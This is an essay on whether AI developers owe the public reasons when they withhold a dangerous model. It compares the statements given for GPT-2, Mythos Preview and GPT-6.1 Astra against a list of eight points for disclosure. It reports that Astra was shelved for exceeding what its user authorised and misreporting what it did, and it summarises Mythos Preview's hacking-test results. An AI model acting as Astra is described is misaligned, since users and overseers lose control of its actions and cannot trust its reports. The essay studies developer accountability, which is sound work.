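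Chinen argues that democratic decision-making breaks down when a government's reasons "cannot be verified or are not based in fact", even if officials give those reasons openly. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, for example, the American government argued its case in Congress and at the United Nations, relying partly on classified information. The debate was vigorous, but both main claims, about Iraq's weapons and its links to terrorists, turned out to be false.

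Sagar's objection is weaker when some of the evidence comes from outside the developer. After the Mythos announcement, people could compare Anthropic's claims with AISI's tests and with what other models found in the same code. The objection is much stronger for GPT-6.1 Astra. One model's ability to hack is a rough guide to what similar models can do, but tests on other models provide little evidence about whether Astra exceeds its instructions.

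### Does a company owe what a government owes?

Most of these arguments are about governments, and some depend on that fact. In Pozen's account, citizens can claim a right to information because the government acts in their name and with their taxes. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* connects the problem of state secrecy to the "content-independent" character of political authority, which means, roughly, that people have a reason to obey a law because of who made it, whatever its content. Nobody has to obey Anthropic, and Anthropic does not claim to act for the public. Pozen also rejects the idea that a government owns its information as a private citizen might, but a company does own most of what it withholds. Firms routinely keep unreleased products secret, and few people think that a carmaker should publish an account of every prototype.

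A government can say that voters gave it the power to keep secrets and can take that power away. OpenAI and Anthropic can't say this, so although their secrecy may break fewer obligations than a government's, it has less democratic support. They are also free to ignore the result if a public debate goes against them.

Bruno (2017), in *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, argues that private actors, like public ones, have duties of transparency. He bases these duties on three ideals of self-government: representation, liberty and equality. Representation mainly concerns governments, but a company can also affect people's liberty, and can become so powerful that they are no longer its owners' equals. The same ideals also permit some concealment, for example to protect deliberation or dissent, so Bruno's argument supports a duty to explain important decisions but not to publish everything.

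A developer has more reason to explain itself to the public when it says its model is dangerous. A prototype car in a locked garage endangers nobody outside, but a company that says its model could help criminals take over other people's computers is describing a risk to those people. They would suffer much of the harm if somebody stole the weights or the model escaped its controls. If the company is wrong about the danger, they go without a tool that could have helped them. Either way, the company has made a decision about their safety, which is a good reason for it to explain itself to them.

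Developers can take on further obligations by presenting their work as science. For *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane conducted 42 interviews with members of the AI research community about new ways of sharing risky work, including the staged release of GPT-2. He explains that researchers who publish a paper at a conference normally also put their code and models online, so that others can check the results and build on them. By publishing GPT-2 as research while withholding the full model, OpenAI wanted the credit of a scientific paper without the usual checks. It therefore owed other researchers an explanation that a firm with an unannounced product would not have owed them.

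A developer that delays a model only because the model is unfinished or unprofitable owes the public very little explanation. It owes reasons when it says the model is dangerous, or when it keeps using a dangerous model itself. Without the second condition, a company could avoid the duty by never announcing anything.

### Reasons without the process

In a 2009 article on political representation, the political scientist Jane Mansbridge distinguished two kinds of openness. Transparency in process lets outsiders see how people reached a decision, for instance by reading the minutes, messages and drafts. Under transparency in rationale, people can decide in private but publish their reasons afterwards. Mansbridge expected them to publish the facts behind those reasons too, which developers often don't do.

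There are good arguments for leaving the process closed. People may speak more frankly and change their minds more easily without an audience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that civil servants who expect others to read their documents may move sensitive discussions from paper to conversation, which leaves less of a record than before. Safety staff at an AI company might well do the same if they knew their messages would become public. But meeting minutes can show that managers overruled the safety staff, which a polished statement of reasons would probably leave out.

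Published reasons do seem to make people more willing to accept a decision. De Fine Licht, Naurin, Esaiasson and Gilljam tested this in *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014). Participants read short fictional accounts of how representatives at a school had made a decision. The accounts varied in how open the process was and whether the representatives explained their decision. Participants accepted the procedure more readily when there was some transparency, and careful reasons given after a closed meeting generally worked as well as an open meeting. The open meeting did better only when the people in it behaved much as democratic theorists hope, listening to one another and arguing on the merits.

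Openness can also backfire. In an earlier experiment on how health services set priorities, de Fine Licht found that learning about the decision process tended to lower people's trust in health care. One likely explanation is that it reminded them that somebody weighs patients' needs against money. A developer's account of how its model could shut down a hospital might also lower trust, even if the developer had handled the matter well.

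AI companies start with little public trust. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The question was about the companies' conduct in general, and people may think better of a decision to hold a product back. The school experiments are also only a loose guide, because their participants had no particular reason to doubt the facts in front of them, while people who read a company's claim that its model is dangerous have to wonder whether the model really does what the company says.

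These studies measure whether people accept a decision, not whether they should. A company could win acceptance with false reasons that are well written, or lose it by explaining true ones badly. For published reasons to help people trust the right companies, they must be easier for an honest developer to give than for a dishonest one. Specific claims meet this condition better than general ones. "Our model is extremely capable at hacking" is hard to prove false, but if a company states how many hacking attempts it ran and how many succeeded, an inspector or former employee who sees the records can show that the numbers are wrong.

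### What a useful statement contains

The arguments so far suggest eight things that a statement of reasons should cover.

1. The route to harm, meaning who or what would cause the damage, how, and to whom. A reader who doesn't know whether the company fears criminals or the model's own conduct cannot judge whether the restriction fits the danger.
2. The evidence and its strength, including the number of attempts, the failures, and which safeguards were on.
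3. What rival models already allow. Chinen points out that the case for protecting an intelligence method weakens when the method is generally known, and the same is true of an ability that anyone can buy.
4. The alternatives the company considered, such as a version with stronger safeguards. Thompson's argument from necessity fails if a less secretive option would have worked.
5. Who gets access and why, with criteria that other organisations can read and use to apply.
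6. Who made the decision and what they stood to gain or lose by it.
7. What the statement leaves out, described by category, so that the omissions are at least shallow secrets.
8. What would end the restriction, and when the company will next review it.

A developer could cover all of this without revealing much. Suppose it reports that its model, with safeguards off, took over a defended test network in 40 of 200 attempts, while the best model on sale succeeded in 2. The developer says it considered selling the model with a filter, but testers got round the filter within a day. Hospitals and maintainers of widely used software may apply for access. The safety committee voted five to two for the restriction, which will probably reduce this year's sales but may help the company win government contracts. The company will review the decision on 1 March and expects to release the model if the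 filter withstands a month of outside testing. The statement leaves out the attack methods, so an attacker would learn mainly that such attacks are possible. Anyone who doubted the company would have several specific claims to investigate.

A company can write such a statement more easily if it collected the material before it decided. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, recommend that AI companies set up review boards drawn from their safety and security teams, complete a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before each decision to share a model, and store dated findings in private repositories. Internal boards would not add an independent opinion, but dated records would make it harder for a company to invent its reasons afterwards, provided someone outside the company could eventually see the records.

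### Three statements compared

The table applies the list to the reasons OpenAI and Anthropic gave for three models. The column on GPT-6.1 Astra relies on press reports of OpenAI's statement and outside experts' reactions to it.

| What to look for | GPT-2, February 2019 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to harm | People use it for fake news, impersonation and spam | Attackers, including beginners, find and exploit unknown flaws | The model exceeds what its user authorised and misreports what it did |
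| Evidence | Samples of its writing and a list of risks | Counts of working attacks, repaired flaws, methods and some costs | Internal tests, with nothing to show how likely harm was |
| Rival models | OpenAI accepted that others could reproduce it | Comparison with earlier Claude models; similar models expected to follow | Nothing reported |
| Alternatives | A smaller version in place of the full one | Broad release, which might favour attackers at first | Nothing reported |
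| Who gets access | A few journalists, but not academics in general | Industry partners and open-source developers, so that they can secure important systems | Nobody outside |
| Who decided, and their interests | OpenAI, which called the decision an experiment | Anthropic, whose own policy did not require it; partners' prices were public | OpenAI, after its researchers raised concerns |
| What is left out | The full model, training code and full dataset | Details of more than 99% of the flaws, some of them covered by hashes | Definitions of key terms, among other things |
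| End of the restriction | A promise to discuss the strategy again in six months | At most 135 days for details of the flaws under hashes; no fixed date for the model in the company's reasoning | Nothing reported |

Anthropic's evidence for Mythos Preview was by far the most detailed. Besides the attacks on Firefox, Carlini and colleagues described a test on about a thousand open-source projects, in which they graded the worst crash a model could cause on a scale from one to five. The earlier Opus 4.6 reached level three once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached level five, complete control of the program, on ten separate targets. Carlini and colleagues also reported that the run that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but they pointed out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, and that the whole search of about a thousand runs cost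 just under $20,000.

In the same statement, Anthropic acknowledged that missing details make some of its claims hard to verify, and offered the hashes as a partial remedy. It also promised advance notice of any change to its practice of having people check each flaw before reporting it. Readers still had to take the company's word for most of the results, but they knew which claims they couldn't check.

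OpenAI's reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was clear in outline but gave outsiders little detail to assess. In the reactions collected by the Science Media Centre, Fazl Barez welcomed the decision but asked for "a way to determine how these decisions were made", along with independent oversight. He wanted some transparency about the process because a better statement of reasons would still have come from the company alone. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments, not AI companies, to lead in setting enforceable limits.

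In OpenAI's defence, a company that declines to sell a faulty product has less to explain than one that sells it. Customers lose little by going without a model that ignores its instructions. The duty to explain is stronger if OpenAI's staff continue to use the model, because the fault could then harm outsiders who had no say in its use, as Hugging Face discovered in July. It would therefore have been useful for OpenAI to say whether it had stopped using the model itself.

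### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, replied in detail the same month to OpenAI's explanation for withholding GPT-2. EFF did not take a position on whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model. It objected that the company had published a bullet-point list of general risks instead of a rigorous assessment, and had shown the full model to a few journalists but not to independent researchers. This led to headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse", while independent researchers had no way to study the risks. EFF also feared that other private laboratories would follow OpenAI's example and publish less of their work.

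EFF's sharpest criticism was of the phrase "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security. In that field, the public eventually learns about a flaw, but OpenAI had no date or plan for releasing the full model. No maintainer could fix the problem either, because society as a whole would have to learn to deal with convincing machine-written text. EFF concluded that no period of secrecy would reduce the risk, which would grow as powerful institutions built similar models.

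EFF was right about the missing date and maintainer, and right that others would rebuild the model, which the team at Brown University did within months. But a delay could still have been useful, for instance to people developing ways to detect machine-written text. OpenAI also kept its promise to discuss its strategy again after six months. It would have had a better answer to EFF, though, if it had explained in February what it hoped to learn in the meantime and what result would lead it to release the model.

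The comparison with responsible disclosure suits Mythos Preview better, because each flaw it found is in software that has a maintainer, and each repair makes the model slightly less dangerous to release. But Anthropic's time limits apply to the flaws, not the model, and people can keep using the model to find new flaws.

### When withholding should end

Wasil and colleagues observe that withholding a model, unlike releasing it, can be reversed later. That is a sound reason for caution when the evidence is unclear. But a company can always use it to justify waiting a little longer, and some of the harm from waiting is permanent. If a hospital suffers an attack that the model could have helped prevent, releasing the model a month later does not undo the damage. The argument also depends on somebody reconsidering the decision, which is more likely if the company has set a date for doing so.

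A developer could set a fixed date for release, as security researchers do for disclosing flaws. It is easy to check whether a developer has met a deadline, but the danger may not have passed by then. The developer could instead name a condition for release, such as the arrival of comparable models from other companies. That condition makes sense if the worry is misuse, but not if the worry is the model's own behavior, since a rival's release doesn't make this model obey its users. A condition can also be so vague that only the company can tell whether it has been met. Anthropic's statement that safety measures must catch up before it releases its new models is nearly that vague.

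The best option is probably for the company to name a condition and a date for review. On that date it would either release the model or publish its current reasons for withholding it. The deadline would not pressure it to release something unsafe, but if it said nothing, the public would know it had broken a promise. Anthropic's delay to its next training run, which it will reconsider in January, already works somewhat like this. The company could make the same commitment for its finished models.

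### What published reasons cannot do

A statement can cover all eight points and still mislead. The company chooses which tests to describe, and outsiders may be unable to repeat them. It also chooses when to explain itself. Bruno gives an example from 2016, when the FBI published records of its investigation of Hillary Clinton "in the interest of transparency". Senator Elizabeth Warren then asked why the FBI had not applied the same principle to its inquiries into the 2008 financial crisis, where it had recommended no prosecutions. An organisation that discloses only when it wants to can use openness for its own purposes. Someone could similarly ask why Anthropic explained itself at length in April and much more briefly in November.

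Sometimes disclosing the reason would itself be hazardous. Under American freedom of information law, an agency may give a "Glomar response", refusing to confirm or deny that a document exists, when even a refusal with reasons would reveal the secret. A developer might be in that position if its model had found a new way to attack a common kind of bank software, since naming the software would tell attackers where to look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Glomar responses can pass Kant's test if people have openly discussed the grounds for using them and there are procedural checks. For a developer, this would mean publishing in advance the kinds of reason it might refuse to state, and giving the full reason to an inspector or regulator each time it refused.

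Published reasons therefore provide only part of what Bovens's definition of accountability requires.

| Step in the accountability relation | What a published statement achieves |
|---|---|
| The developer explains and justifies its conduct | Satisfied, if the statement is specific |
| It does so to a particular forum | Not satisfied by a web page addressed to everyone |
| The forum can question it | Not satisfied, because the developer can ignore questions |
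| The forum can judge its answers | Partly satisfied, where outsiders have evidence of their own |
| The developer may face consequences | Partly satisfied, through bad publicity and penalties for false statements |

A developer can supply the second and third steps voluntarily by sending its statement to a named body and agreeing to answer that body's questions in public. A parliamentary committee could serve as that body for a withheld model without seeing the model. It could ask how many times the company ran a test, who voted against the decision, or why the review date had passed without an announcement. Most of the answers would still have to come from the company, but they would be on the record, and an inspector or a former employee could later produce documents that contradict them.
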